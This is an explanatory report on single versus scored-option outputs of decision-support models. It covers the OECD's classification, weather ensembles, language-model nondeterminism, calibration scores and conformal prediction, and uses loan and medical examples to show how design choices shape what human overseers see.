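# Deterministic and probabilistic models: single recommendations, scored options and the oversight of automated decisions

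## What the distinction is and where it comes from

Some computer models that support decisions return a single answer, such as "approve" or "refuse". Others return several possible answers, each with a figure for how likely it is, how well it would hold up or what it might cost. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2022) calls the first kind deterministic and the second probabilistic in its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, a checklist for describing AI systems to policymakers. Computer scientists also call a program deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input, but this report uses the OECD's sense.

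An invented loan application shows the difference. A woman asks a bank for €20,000 over five years. She earns €2,500 a month after tax and already pays €650 a month on other debts. The new loan would add about €400. The bank's program has one rule, which is to refuse the loan if debt payments would take more than 40% of income. Her payments would come to €1,050, or 42%, so the program returns "refuse".

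She takes the same application to a second bank, which uses a statistical model built from records of past loans. The model returns three loan options, each with an estimated probability of default: 12% for €20,000 over five years, 9% for €20,000 over seven years, and 5% for €12,000 over five years. The loan officer can offer any of the three, or none.

The OECD defines a model as a representation of all or part of the world outside the AI system, in a form that a computer can work with. This includes the second bank's statistics and also the first bank's rule, because the OECD counts rules that people write by hand as models. Inference is the use of a model on new data, here the woman's application, to derive a prediction, a recommendation or some other outcome. The output is the result of inference, here either the word "refuse" or the list of three terms with their percentages. A recommendation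 is an option for action that a person or another system may accept or reject.

A decision is the choice to act on a recommendation, and the OECD formally reserves it for humans. Its 2019 principles listed decisions among the outputs of an AI system. Its later framework removed the word on the ground that the system's human creators make the actual decisions. The framework still has a category for systems that act on their own output without human involvement, so the change establishes who is responsible for a decision more than it describes what happens in practice. The distinction also has some legal weight, because European data protection law gives people a right against automated decision-making in some circumstances.

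A decision rule often turns the model's figures into a recommendation. The second bank might set its software to propose the largest loan with a default probability below 10%. The officer would then see only one offer, €20,000 over seven years, although the model had calculated three probabilities.

### The OECD's texts from 2019 to 2023

The OECD began its work on describing AI systems by asking an expert group, AIGO, to scope principles for trustworthy AI. *Scoping the OECD AI Principles* presents the group's account of what an AI system is and the stages it passes through. That work contributed to the Recommendation on AI, which the OECD Council adopted on 22 May 2019. *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, an OECD book from the same year, summarises the group's description of an AI system, which takes in data about an environment, turns the data into models, and uses model inference "to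 formulate options for information or action". The description doesn't specify how many options reach the user, or in what form.

A second group, of more than sixty experts, then worked on a way to sort AI systems by the features that matter for policy. The OECD (2021) published a draft for public comment, with comments due by 30 June 2021. A short passage in the draft compares deterministic and probabilistic models. The final framework, which the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy approved in January 2022, repeats that passage almost word for word.

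The passage describes deterministic models only briefly. They follow precise "if this, then that" rules and generate a single outcome. The first bank's 40% rule fits this description exactly.

The OECD describes probabilistic models as inferring several possible models that could explain the data. It is uncertain which of these to use, so their outcomes are uncertain too. Probabilistic models quantify this uncertainty. Different outcomes have different levels of "performance measures like level of confidence, robustness or risk", and developers can use different inference techniques to optimise different measures.

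The OECD begins with alternative models, whereas the alternatives in the loan example were loan terms. Suppose the second bank's analysts fit two models to the same past loans, and both match the records about equally well. For the same applicant and the same terms, one model gives a default probability of 9% and the other 14%. The analysts then have two estimates of the same risk before comparing any loan terms.

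In a note the OECD lists three places from which such uncertainty can come:

- *Structure.* Is a linear regression (a weighted sum of the inputs) or a neural network the better choice, and if a network, with how many layers?
- *Parameters.* Which values inside the chosen model predict best? For the bank, one of these might be the weight that a missed payment carries.
- *Noise.* The OECD's examples are pixel noise and blur in images. The counterpart in a loan file would be a misreported salary.

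According to the OECD, a single system can combine deterministic and probabilistic models, and the same model can give different results depending on how people use it. Inference is deterministic when the model's parameter values fully determine the outcome, with no random variation. Probabilistic inference may be better suited to settings that contain random variation. The framework's checklist therefore includes the question of whether the model "is used in a deterministic or probabilistic manner", which concerns how the model is used as much as how it is built.

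The OECD gives policymakers three reasons to care whether a model is probabilistic, but cites no study for them. The distinction affects testing, which falls under the OECD principle on robustness, security and safety. It also affects explainability, which has its own principle, and the OECD notes that probabilistic models can generate several outcomes with information about their uncertainty. The third reason is reproducibility, because such models contain an element of randomness and "a specific outcome may not easily be reproducible". An auditor who reruns the woman's application at the first bank will get "refuse" again and can check the arithmetic by hand. At the second bank, if the model draws random samples to make its estimates, a rerun might put the seven-year loan at 8.7% or 9.4%.

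The framework gives a further reason in a passage on systems made of several models. According to the OECD, combining models often improves accuracy, but errors can spread and multiply more easily, especially when later models don't properly account for the uncertainty in what they receive. If a model outputs only "refuse", the next program in the chain has no information about how uncertain that result is.

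### An optional criterion

The OECD does not require anyone to say whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic. It puts this criterion in curly brackets, with the qualification "where objective and consistent information is available". The brackets mark criteria that matter but for which such information has been hard to find. Some of the information concerns technical details of the model, and companies may treat some of it as trade secrets. The OECD's 2021 draft had already marked the whole section on inference as optional. The final version moved transparency and explainability out of the optional group but kept the deterministic–probabilistic criterion in it.

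The OECD had some evidence that people have trouble with technical criteria. In June 2021 it ran an online survey in which members of the public used the draft to classify seven example systems, including a credit-scoring system and a voice assistant. It received more than 850 responses, 151 of them complete. Respondents agreed noticeably more often about who a system affects, and in what economic setting, than about its technical features. Average consistency was 59% on the type of model (rules that people wrote, statistics learned from data, or a mixture). When asked whether a model was generative or discriminative, meaning roughly whether it produces new material or sorts what it receives, 31% of answers were blank or uncertain. The published table has no figure for "deterministic or probabilistic", so the survey doesn't show whether two people would give the same system the same label.

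The OECD's experts classified four systems as worked examples. They marked AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go, as both deterministic and probabilistic, and did the same for a system that helps run a factory. They marked the language model GPT-3 and a credit-scoring system as deterministic, although in the same table they describe the credit-scoring system's score as a probability.

The framework gives no reasons for these entries. A plausible explanation for credit scoring is that the bank turns the probability into a single score and the score into a yes or a no, so the use is deterministic even if the underlying model is not. This explanation fits GPT-3 less well, and the experts may have used the computing sense of "deterministic" for some systems and the OECD's own sense for others.

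Elsewhere in the framework, the OECD contrasts one answer with several without using the terms "deterministic" or "probabilistic". In its table of the tasks that AI systems perform, it notes that a recognition system often outputs one label ("this is a cat"), while a system that personalises content usually outputs a ranking. A ranking lists several options in order of preference, but need not include probabilities.

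The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. The definition is part of the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a legal instrument that offers governments a common understanding of such terms. The new wording keeps the idea that a system infers outputs from its input. It lists both recommendations and decisions among those outputs, so it includes the word that the framework's experts had removed. It does not distinguish between deterministic and probabilistic models, so the 2022 framework remains the source for that distinction.

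### Three measures and two loan officers

The OECD passage names confidence, robustness and risk without defining them, and they are easily confused. Confidence is the stated probability that an output is correct or, in another use, that an option is the best one available. Robustness is how far an output or recommendation holds up when the inputs, data, model or assumptions change. For example, one could test whether the figure for the seven-year loan would still be below 10% if the woman's salary were a tenth lower. Risk is the size and probability of the losses that may follow from acting on a recommendation, and is unrelated here to the legal category of "high-risk" systems. The second bank's percentages are measures of risk, since each is the probability of a loss, but they don't show how sure anyone can be that the model's estimates are right.

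How this affects the person at the desk depends on how much that person can do. In the OECD's entry for the credit-scoring system, the user is a bank employee, whom the experts class as an "amateur", meaning someone with no training in the system. The applicant cannot opt out. The system has low autonomy, which on the OECD's scale means that it acts on its output only if the human agrees. Much therefore depends on the employee's agreement and on the information he has when he gives it.

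At the first bank, the output he sees is the word "refuse". It gives him no grounds for disagreeing, so he has to find them in the text of the rule, the application or what he knows of the customer. His screen doesn't show by how much the woman missed the limit or what size of loan would have passed. If he looks up the rule, he can check it completely and will find that she missed the limit by €50 a month. He might also work out that a loan of €12,000, at roughly €240 a month, would have passed.

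His counterpart at the second bank immediately sees the smaller loan and roughly how much more risk the bank takes by lending more. He can turn down one option by choosing another, without contradicting the software. But he has to decide for himself whether 9% is acceptable, and he can't easily check where the figure came from. Checking the 40% rule meant redoing one line of arithmetic, whereas the 9% comes from a model that somebody else fitted to thousands of loans he has never seen.

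## How a model's output becomes one recommendation or several

The second bank's model calculated three probabilities for the woman's loan, but its officer might see only one offer. An application passes through four steps (input, computation, decision rule and display), and the bank can lose information about alternatives or uncertainty at each of them.

Suppose the woman works shifts and earns between €2,200 and €2,800 a month. The form has only one box for monthly pay, so she enters €2,500 and the software starts from that number. In a €2,800 month, her debt payments would be 37.5% of her income, and she would pass even the first bank's 40% rule.

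If the software averages two estimates from the analysts' models, 9% and 14%, it passes on 11.5%, and nobody at a later stage can tell that the estimates differed.

The decision rule's 10% limit then removes two of the three loan options. Finally, the screen shows the remaining option, perhaps as "Offer €20,000 over seven years", with or without the 9%.

Some of these losses are easier to repair than others. The bank can redesign a screen in an afternoon, and if it stored the probabilities, it can also recover the options that the decision rule removed. If the computation never produced any alternatives, somebody has to build or run a different model. Only the woman can supply the information that the form didn't collect. So an overseer who demands more information on the screen will get it only if an earlier step produced it.

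### Eight outputs for the same loan

Her original request was for €20,000 over five years, and the model gave a 12% probability of default. In this example, it also gives a 66% probability that she repays on time and a 22% probability that she pays late but in full. The table shows eight designs a bank could choose for this request.

| Form of output | How the software arrives at it | What the officer sees |
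|---|---|---|
| Fired rule | Debt payments exceed 40% of income | "Refuse" |
| Highest-scoring option | Takes the most probable outcome | "Repays on time" |
| Yes or no from a threshold | Compares 12% with a 10% limit | "No" |
| Top *k* options, here two | Lists the two most probable outcomes | "Repays on time; pays late" |
| Prediction set | Adds outcomes, most probable first, until they total at least 90% | "Repays on time; pays late; defaults" |
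| Ensemble of scenarios | Simulates 50 possible futures for her job and income | Fifty futures, with a default in six |
| Sampled text answer | A language model writes a comment, drawing its words partly at random | "She can probably afford this loan." |
| Abstention | Makes no recommendation between 8% and 15% | "Officer to decide" |

The highest-scoring option, "Repays on time", and the threshold result, "No", seem to contradict each other, although both use the same probabilities. The applicant will most likely repay on time, but a 12% chance of default is more than this bank accepts. A loan officer would probably lend after seeing only the first result and refuse after seeing only the second.

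The list of two leaves out default, the outcome the bank most needs to know about. The designer chose the length of that list in advance, whereas a prediction set includes as many outcomes as it takes to reach a total probability of 90%. The first two outcomes total 88%, so the software adds the third, default. If default had a probability of 9%, the first two would total 91% and the set would leave it out. Whether such sets contain the right answer 90% of the time depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

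An ensemble preserves whole scenarios as well as a percentage. The officer can open the six scenarios that end in default and may find that the applicant loses her job in all of them, which he couldn't learn from "12%". The language model's comment reads like a considered judgement but is one of many the model might have written. When the system abstains, the officer has no recommendation to accept or reject, but he learns that the bank considers the case too close to leave to software.

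### One weather forecast or fifty-one

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two versions of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). AIFS Single produces one forecast at a time, and AIFS ENS, the ensemble version, produces 51. Both were trained on decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere changes over six hours, and they repeat that step to forecast up to 15 days ahead. ECMWF has run AIFS Single operationally since 25 February 2025 and AIFS ENS since 1 July 2025, and it upgraded both to version 2 on 12 May 2026.

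ECMWF trained AIFS Single to minimise the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and actual weather. Suppose low cloud will cover either all of a town's sky or none of it, with equal probability. A forecast of 50% cover misses by 50 points either way, so its squared error is always 2,500. A forecast of 0% is right half the time and misses by 100 points the other half, so its average squared error is 5,000. Training therefore pushes the model towards 50%, even though 50% cover is not one of the possible outcomes.

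Something similar happens in real forecasts. According to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, cover by stratus, a low layer of cloud, is commonly 0% or 100%, but the AIFS Single value usually lies in between. ECMWF attributes the model's overly smooth maps in general to squared-error training, and the arithmetic suggests that the cloud problem has the same cause. Successive versions have reduced the smoothing. Because the alternatives disappear during the computation, a forecaster who sees "50%" can't tell whether it means that clear and overcast skies are both likely or that cloud will cover half the sky.

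For the first version of AIFS ENS, ECMWF used a different measure of error, the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. In its basic form, where lower is better, it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

In this formula, y is the actual weather, X and X′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble, and E means "on average". The first term penalises forecasts that are far from the truth, and the second rewards differences between forecasts. In the cloud example, an ensemble whose members all show 50% scores 50 − 0 = 50. If half the members show 0% and the other half 100%, the score improves to 50 − 25 = 25, because the second term is half the average difference of 50. Training now favours a model that keeps both clear and overcast skies among its forecasts. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* records another change to the training measure for version 2, but the ensemble stayed at 51 members.

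Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the software generates the members by adding random noise inside the network, so a different random seed (the starting number for a random-number generator) gives a different forecast. In the first version, 50 members also started from slightly altered estimates of the current weather, while the remaining member, the control, started from the unaltered estimate. The control run in ECMWF's older physics-based ensemble contains no random variation, so users can treat it as a reference forecast. The AIFS ENS control does contain random variation, and none of the 51 members has special status as the main forecast.

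In April 2025 Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Lang and Magnusson report that AIFS ENS underestimated the peak but indicated early that an extreme event was possible. They also found that the ensemble's spread was larger than its errors for a range of measurements high in the atmosphere. So if 10 of the 51 members forecast heavy rain, 20% is not necessarily a reliable probability.

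When it launched the ensemble, ECMWF (2025) argued that the full range of scenarios is much more valuable to users than the single forecast, however accurate, but it cited no study of users. It has kept the single forecast, AIFS Single, and adds it to the ensemble as a 52nd member in its tropical cyclone products.

ECMWF calls AIFS Single its "deterministic" model, meaning that it gives one forecast. In computing, the word implies that a result can be reproduced exactly, which ECMWF does not promise. It warns that outside users who run the published model will get results similar to the official forecast, but not identical to the last bit. This is partly because they get starting data that ECMWF has processed differently, and partly because of "the non-determinism of GPUs", the graphics processors that run the model.

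### Why a language model's answer changes

Chatbots have made this kind of variation familiar. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) treats the random draw of the next token from these probabilities as the clearest built-in source of variation.

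A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has score z<sub>i</sub> and the temperature is T, its probability is

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>/T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>/T)

Suppose a bank asks a language model to complete the sentence "The application should be", and the only candidates are "approved", "refused" and "reviewed", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so about a third of identical applications would get a word other than "approved", and each officer would see only one of the three words. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At temperature zero, the formula no longer applies, and the software takes the token with the highest score.

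A sampled answer can be repeated. Computers draw the random numbers for sampling from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the answer will be the same every time if the seed, model, input text, settings and numerical environment all stay fixed.

A small difference between runs can grow because each token becomes part of the text that the model continues. The effect is larger in an agent, a system that uses a language model to take actions as well as write. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support agent might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the customer's account in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third, but the customer sees only one of these runs.

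Showing all the alternatives would be hard. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> sequences of 20 tokens. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, but it does not produce a short list of complete answers like the second bank's three loan offers. To get such a list, a designer has to sample several answers and group them, or restrict the model to a few fixed choices.

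Models often give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote with the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why, and later engineering work builds on that explanation. He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight that he was born in "New York City".

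The differences begin with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it stores as 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238 and stores 1,240. Real processors keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model selects.

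A GPU that multiplies the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gives the same result each time, down to the last bit, and the usual calculation for generating text doesn't depend on which of the GPU's cores finishes first. He found that the unpredictable finishing times of these parallel cores are therefore not the main reason the order changes, although many engineers had assumed they were.

To save time, servers group requests from different users into a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. The kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU) split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can get a different answer. If all users sent exactly the same requests again and the server grouped them in the same way, it would return the same answers. A single user can't arrange that, and she can't see why her answer changed.

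The company fixed this with "batch-invariant" kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds on the best deterministic version, compared with 26 seconds on the standard software.

Others soon took up the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, and its rival vLLM has one too. But *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, the whole batch has to go through the slower kernels, and the server's output falls by 56%. Operators mostly confine deterministic modes to debugging and verification because, according to the paper, their overhead is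 too high for ordinary service.

More recent work has reduced the slowdown considerably. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed that the problem affects answers as well as wording. When they changed only the load on a standard SGLang server, its answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems (2.5%). They also found a cause that batch-invariant kernels alone don't remove. The server chooses which kernel to use partly by batch size, and two kernels that calculate the same sum can round it differently. Existing deterministic modes avoid this by always using one conservative kernel for each operation, and take 1.6 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard software. Detent keeps the faster kernels but fixes the choice among them in advance, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. These are the developers' own measurements on two models, and users still have to supply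 batch-invariant kernels.

Even a perfectly repeatable server may still give a different answer next month. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling users. An agent also reads web pages and databases that change between runs, and fixing the seed doesn't prevent those changes.

### Two questions in one word

The word "deterministic" is used to mean two things: that the same input always gives the same output, and that the output shows one outcome rather than several with some measure of how likely they are. Some real systems have both properties, some have only the first, some have only the second, and some have neither.

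| | Shows one outcome | Shows several outcomes or probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Same input, same output** | Qwen3-235B at temperature zero with batch-invariant kernels | ResNet-50, an image classifier, on fixed hardware and software with a fixed batch |
| **Output can vary** | Qwen3-235B at temperature zero on an ordinary server | AIFS ENS with new random seeds |

ResNet-50 is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Its weights are fixed after training, so it performs the same arithmetic each time it processes a given photograph. The output is always the same set of probabilities, one for each category, which show how uncertain the classification is. For example, it might give 80% to one breed of dog and 15% to another.

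Qwen3-235B appears twice because the first question concerns the whole installation, including the server and its traffic. The second question also depends on choices outside the model. For example, if an app shows only the most probable of ResNet-50's 1,000 categories, its users get one outcome.

The first bank's 40% rule fits the OECD's definition of a deterministic model and is deterministic in either sense. Qwen3-235B on an ordinary server doesn't fit the definition, because it gives a single outcome but doesn't follow "if this, then that" rules or reliably repeat its output. ResNet-50 doesn't fit either, because it repeats its output but gives 1,000 probabilities. The OECD experts called GPT-3 "deterministic", which is reasonable if they meant that a user gets one text at a time, but wrong if they meant that she would get the same text again under ordinary sampling.

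The OECD separately classes *inference* as deterministic if the parameter values fully determine the outcome. This test concerns repeatability, so ResNet-50 meets it even though it returns probabilities. However, the test doesn't account for batching. Qwen3-235B's parameters never changed during the 1,000 Feynman requests, and at temperature zero the software didn't pick tokens at random, yet the answers differed because the batches differed.

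The OECD is right that probabilistic models can generate several outcomes with information about their uncertainty, as AIFS ENS and ResNet-50 both do. But its idea of several rival models fits the bank's analysts better than it fits AIFS ENS, in which one trained network produces all 51 forecasts.

The OECD's warning that randomness makes outcomes hard to reproduce is the most likely to mislead in practice. The warning holds for AIFS ENS if nobody has saved the random seeds. But a credit-scoring model with fixed weights can return a default probability of 12%, and exactly 12% again whenever an auditor reruns the file. An auditor who reran AIFS Single, which ECMWF calls deterministic, would get a slightly different forecast.

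## How confidence is measured

A model can give the woman the same 12% probability of default on every rerun and still be wrong. The outcome of her loan can't show whether it is, because both repayment and default are compatible with 12%. To check, the bank has to compare many such probabilities with whether its borrowers later defaulted.

### A likely prediction and a good option

The bank's model put the probability that she repays on time at 66%, which is its confidence in a prediction. Confidence that lending is the best option also depends on what each outcome is worth. Suppose the bank earns €2,000 if she repays, on time or late, and loses €10,000 if she defaults. At a default probability of 12%, it gains €560 on average by lending (0.88 × 2,000 − 0.12 × 10,000). If a default cost €16,000 instead, the bank would lose €160 on average, so refusing the loan would be the better option even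 though the prediction is the same.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who assesses skin conditions from photographs patients send. Even if she thinks psoriasis is more likely than melanoma, a dangerous cancer, it may be better to follow up as if the condition were melanoma, because the patient loses valuable time if a cancer is missed.

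Confidence in an option is also harder to check than confidence in a prediction. If the bank lends €20,000 over seven years, it finds out whether the woman repays that loan, but never whether she would have repaid the €12,000 loan. Most common measures therefore test predictions.

### Uncertainty that more data could reduce

The bank analysts' two models gave 9% and 14% for the same loan. More records of past loans would probably bring these estimates closer together, but no number of records will show whether this woman loses her job in three years. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data could reduce it, and aleatoric if it would remain anyway.

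A single percentage combines epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, with uncertainty that comes from ambiguity in the question itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard scores do not distinguish between them, although they call for different responses. More training or a search for missing facts helps with epistemic uncertainty, but if the question is ambiguous, the system may do better to abstain.

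Epistemic uncertainty is difficult to report separately. The bank can check a forecast of default against actual defaults, but it can't check a claim about how far the 9% might lie from the true probability, because nobody ever observes the true probability. Hullman and colleagues cite a formal result that no scoring formula can train a model to report this second-level uncertainty faithfully. Bayesian models can express it because they start from explicit assumptions about their parameters, but the answer then depends partly on those assumptions.

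Seeing "9%, but perhaps anywhere from 4% to 20%" rather than only "9%" would give an officer a reason to ask for more payslips before deciding.

### Calibration and its scores

A system is calibrated if the outputs it gives a confidence of *p* are right a fraction *p* of the time. Suppose a system gives 80% confidence in each of 200 cases and is right in 140 of them. Its accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. Calibration is measured over the whole batch, so it doesn't show which 60 outputs are wrong.

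The Brier score measures the squared distance between each stated confidence and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> (p<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>)²

Here N is the number of cases, p<sub>i</sub> is the stated confidence in case i, and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower score is better. In the example, each of the 140 right answers contributes 0.04 and each of the 60 wrong ones 0.64, for an average of 0.22. The score is "proper", meaning that a system gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns.

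Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ<sub>m</sub> (n<sub>m</sub>/N) × |acc<sub>m</sub> − conf<sub>m</sub>|

Bin m contains n<sub>m</sub> cases, acc<sub>m</sub> is the share of them that were right, and conf<sub>m</sub> is their average stated confidence. All 200 cases in the example fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.10.

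Researchers use a third score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), to measure whether the system is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Neither formula measures this directly. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

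The table applies all three to four imaginary systems. Each gives right answers on 140 of the same 200 cases.

| What the system states | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every case | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every case | 0.21 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 100 cases (90 right), 50% on the rest (50 right) | 0.17 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 100% and 60% on those same two groups | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.74 |

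A system that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its scores are useless for deciding which cases a person should check. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this failure, in which ECE is zero and the ranking is no better than chance. A system that reports 100% confidence on half its cases and 60% on the rest may be overconfident by 10 points throughout, but a supervisor with time to check only half the cases could use its scores to choose the half more likely to contain errors.

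The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. As a result, the 10-point overconfidence in the first row raises the score by only 0.01 compared with the second row. The score also falls when the questions get easier, so a low score is hard to interpret on its own.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 72% confidence, of which 78 are right, and another 100 at 78% confidence, of which 72 are right. A single bin from 70% to 80% shows no error, because the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%. Two bins that meet at 75% show an error of 6 percentage points. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence of the same size.

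None of the three scores accounts for how serious a mistake is. According to Hullman and colleagues, ECE sets only a loose upper limit on what a person can lose by trusting the stated probabilities.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The loan example built its prediction set by adding outcomes until their probabilities totaled 90%, so the set was only as reliable as those probabilities. Conformal prediction avoids this dependence by using a record of how the model did on cases with known answers. The following example applies the most common version, split conformal prediction, to a hypothetical program that names skin conditions from photographs.

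1. The developers set aside 99 photographs with known diagnoses that they did not use in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. They score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true condition. If the model gave the true condition 70%, the score is 0.30, and if it gave it only 10%, the score is 0.90.
3. They sort the scores and pick a cutoff. For n cases and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases that is the 90th smallest score. Say it is 0.82.
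4. For a new photograph, the program scores every possible condition in the same way, as 1 minus its probability, and includes each one whose score does not exceed 0.82.

For one new patient the result might be:

| Condition | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Psoriasis | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Ringworm | 0.15 | 0.85 | No |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

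The doctor sees "eczema, psoriasis". The model's probabilities for these two total 80%, although the target was 90%. The 90% comes from the calibration cases. The new patient's true condition also has a score, which nobody knows yet. If she comes from the same source as the 99 calibration patients, her score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, in which case it does not exceed the cutoff and the set contains her true condition.

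This reasoning holds however poor the model is. A poor model gives low probabilities to many true conditions, which raises the cutoff and makes the sets larger. At a cutoff of 0.96, the set for this patient would contain all four conditions, so it would be certain to include the right one but wouldn't help the doctor choose between them.

The simple score can produce an empty set when the model is most uncertain. If a program gave each of ten possible conditions a probability of 10%, every score would be 0.90 and the set would be empty. Other scores add up the probabilities from the most likely condition down to the true one. They tend to give larger sets for harder cases, which is closer to what a doctor would expect.

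### Whom the 90% describes

The guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose the program serves 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a skin tone that was rare in its training photographs. If the set contains the true condition for 70% of these 200 and 95% of the other 800, it contains the true condition for 900 of the 1,000 patients. The clinic can truthfully report 90%, but a patient from the smaller group has a 30% chance that her condition is missing from the set.

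Developers can aim for conformal sets that contain the correct answer 90% of the time within each group if they name the groups beforehand and have enough calibration cases for each. They can't promise that rate for every individual without making assumptions about how the data arise. Hullman and colleagues found that some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

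The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. A clinic that happened to draw 99 easy photographs would set its cutoff too low and keep using it. With 99 cases, the long-run rate is typically within about three percentage points of 90%, and four times as many cases would halve that margin.

All of this requires the new cases to resemble the calibration cases. The formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would make no statistical difference. A new camera, a different mix of patients or an outbreak can violate this assumption. If the true conditions of only 75% of new patients now score 0.82 or less, coverage has fallen to 75%, though the screen may still show 90%.

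Statisticians have developed ways to correct for shifts in the data. One gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, which requires some knowledge of the shift. Another moves the cutoff after each observed miss. A weather service could easily use this second method because it learns the outcome within days, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a five-year loan ends in default.

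### Can a doctor act on a prediction set?

Hullman and colleagues argue that even a valid coverage guarantee fits poorly with what decision makers want. If a doctor has calibrated probabilities and no other information, her best course is to multiply the loss from each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the lowest total. Suppose an unnecessary referral has a loss of 1 and a missed melanoma a loss of 100. At a melanoma probability of 5%, failing to refer has an expected loss of 5, so she refers. The set "eczema, psoriasis" leaves out melanoma, and a doctor who sees only the set cannot do this calculation.

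The set also doesn't show which of its members is more likely. In an example from the paper, states A, B and C have prior probabilities of one half, one third and one sixth, and the decision maker sees a set containing B and C. If she gives the set its target probability of 95% and keeps her old odds between B and C, she gets 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A. If she treats the set's members as equally likely, she gets 50% each for B and C. A very cautious person would ignore the probabilities and choose the action with the least bad worst case. Someone with a long record of past sets and their outcomes would rely on that record and wouldn't separately need the 95%. The set and its guarantee don't determine which of these approaches someone who wants the lowest average loss should follow.

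Another argument concerns what the doctor already knows. The set would add nothing if she fully understood how photographs relate to diseases, and it would be odd to leave the final decision to her if she had no such understanding. Real doctors are somewhere in between, and they often have information that the model lacks, for example from talking to the patient. This extra information is a problem for calibrated probabilities too, as the paper acknowledges, because a probability calibrated on the photograph alone may be wrong for someone who knows more.

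Kiyani and colleagues (2025) took the opposing position a month before the critique, in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. They consider people who want a high probability that the result will not fall below some level. They prove that the best policy for such people is equivalent to forming a well-designed prediction set and then cautiously choosing the action with the best worst case. A set therefore contains everything these people need to make the decision. Hullman and colleagues discuss this result and accept that such caution may be reasonable in diagnosis and treatment. They also accept that a short list can save a busy doctor's attention, though experiments with people have mostly found small benefits.

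Later theoretical work narrows the gap. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) derives a decision rule for expected loss and the prediction sets that suit it best. The rule still assumes a cautious user, because it guards against the worst distribution of outcomes that the coverage guarantee allows. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) identifies a further problem when the action affects the outcome, as a choice of loan terms does.

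Suppose the bank builds a set of possible outcomes for each of two loan offers, and each set contains the true outcome for 90 of 100 customers. The set for offer A wrongly leaves out default for ten customers, and the set for offer B does so for ten others. If officers always choose the offer whose set excludes default, all 20 customers may get an offer whose set was wrong, and coverage for the chosen offers would then be 80%. The paper addresses this by requiring coverage for the outcome of the option that the decision maker chooses.

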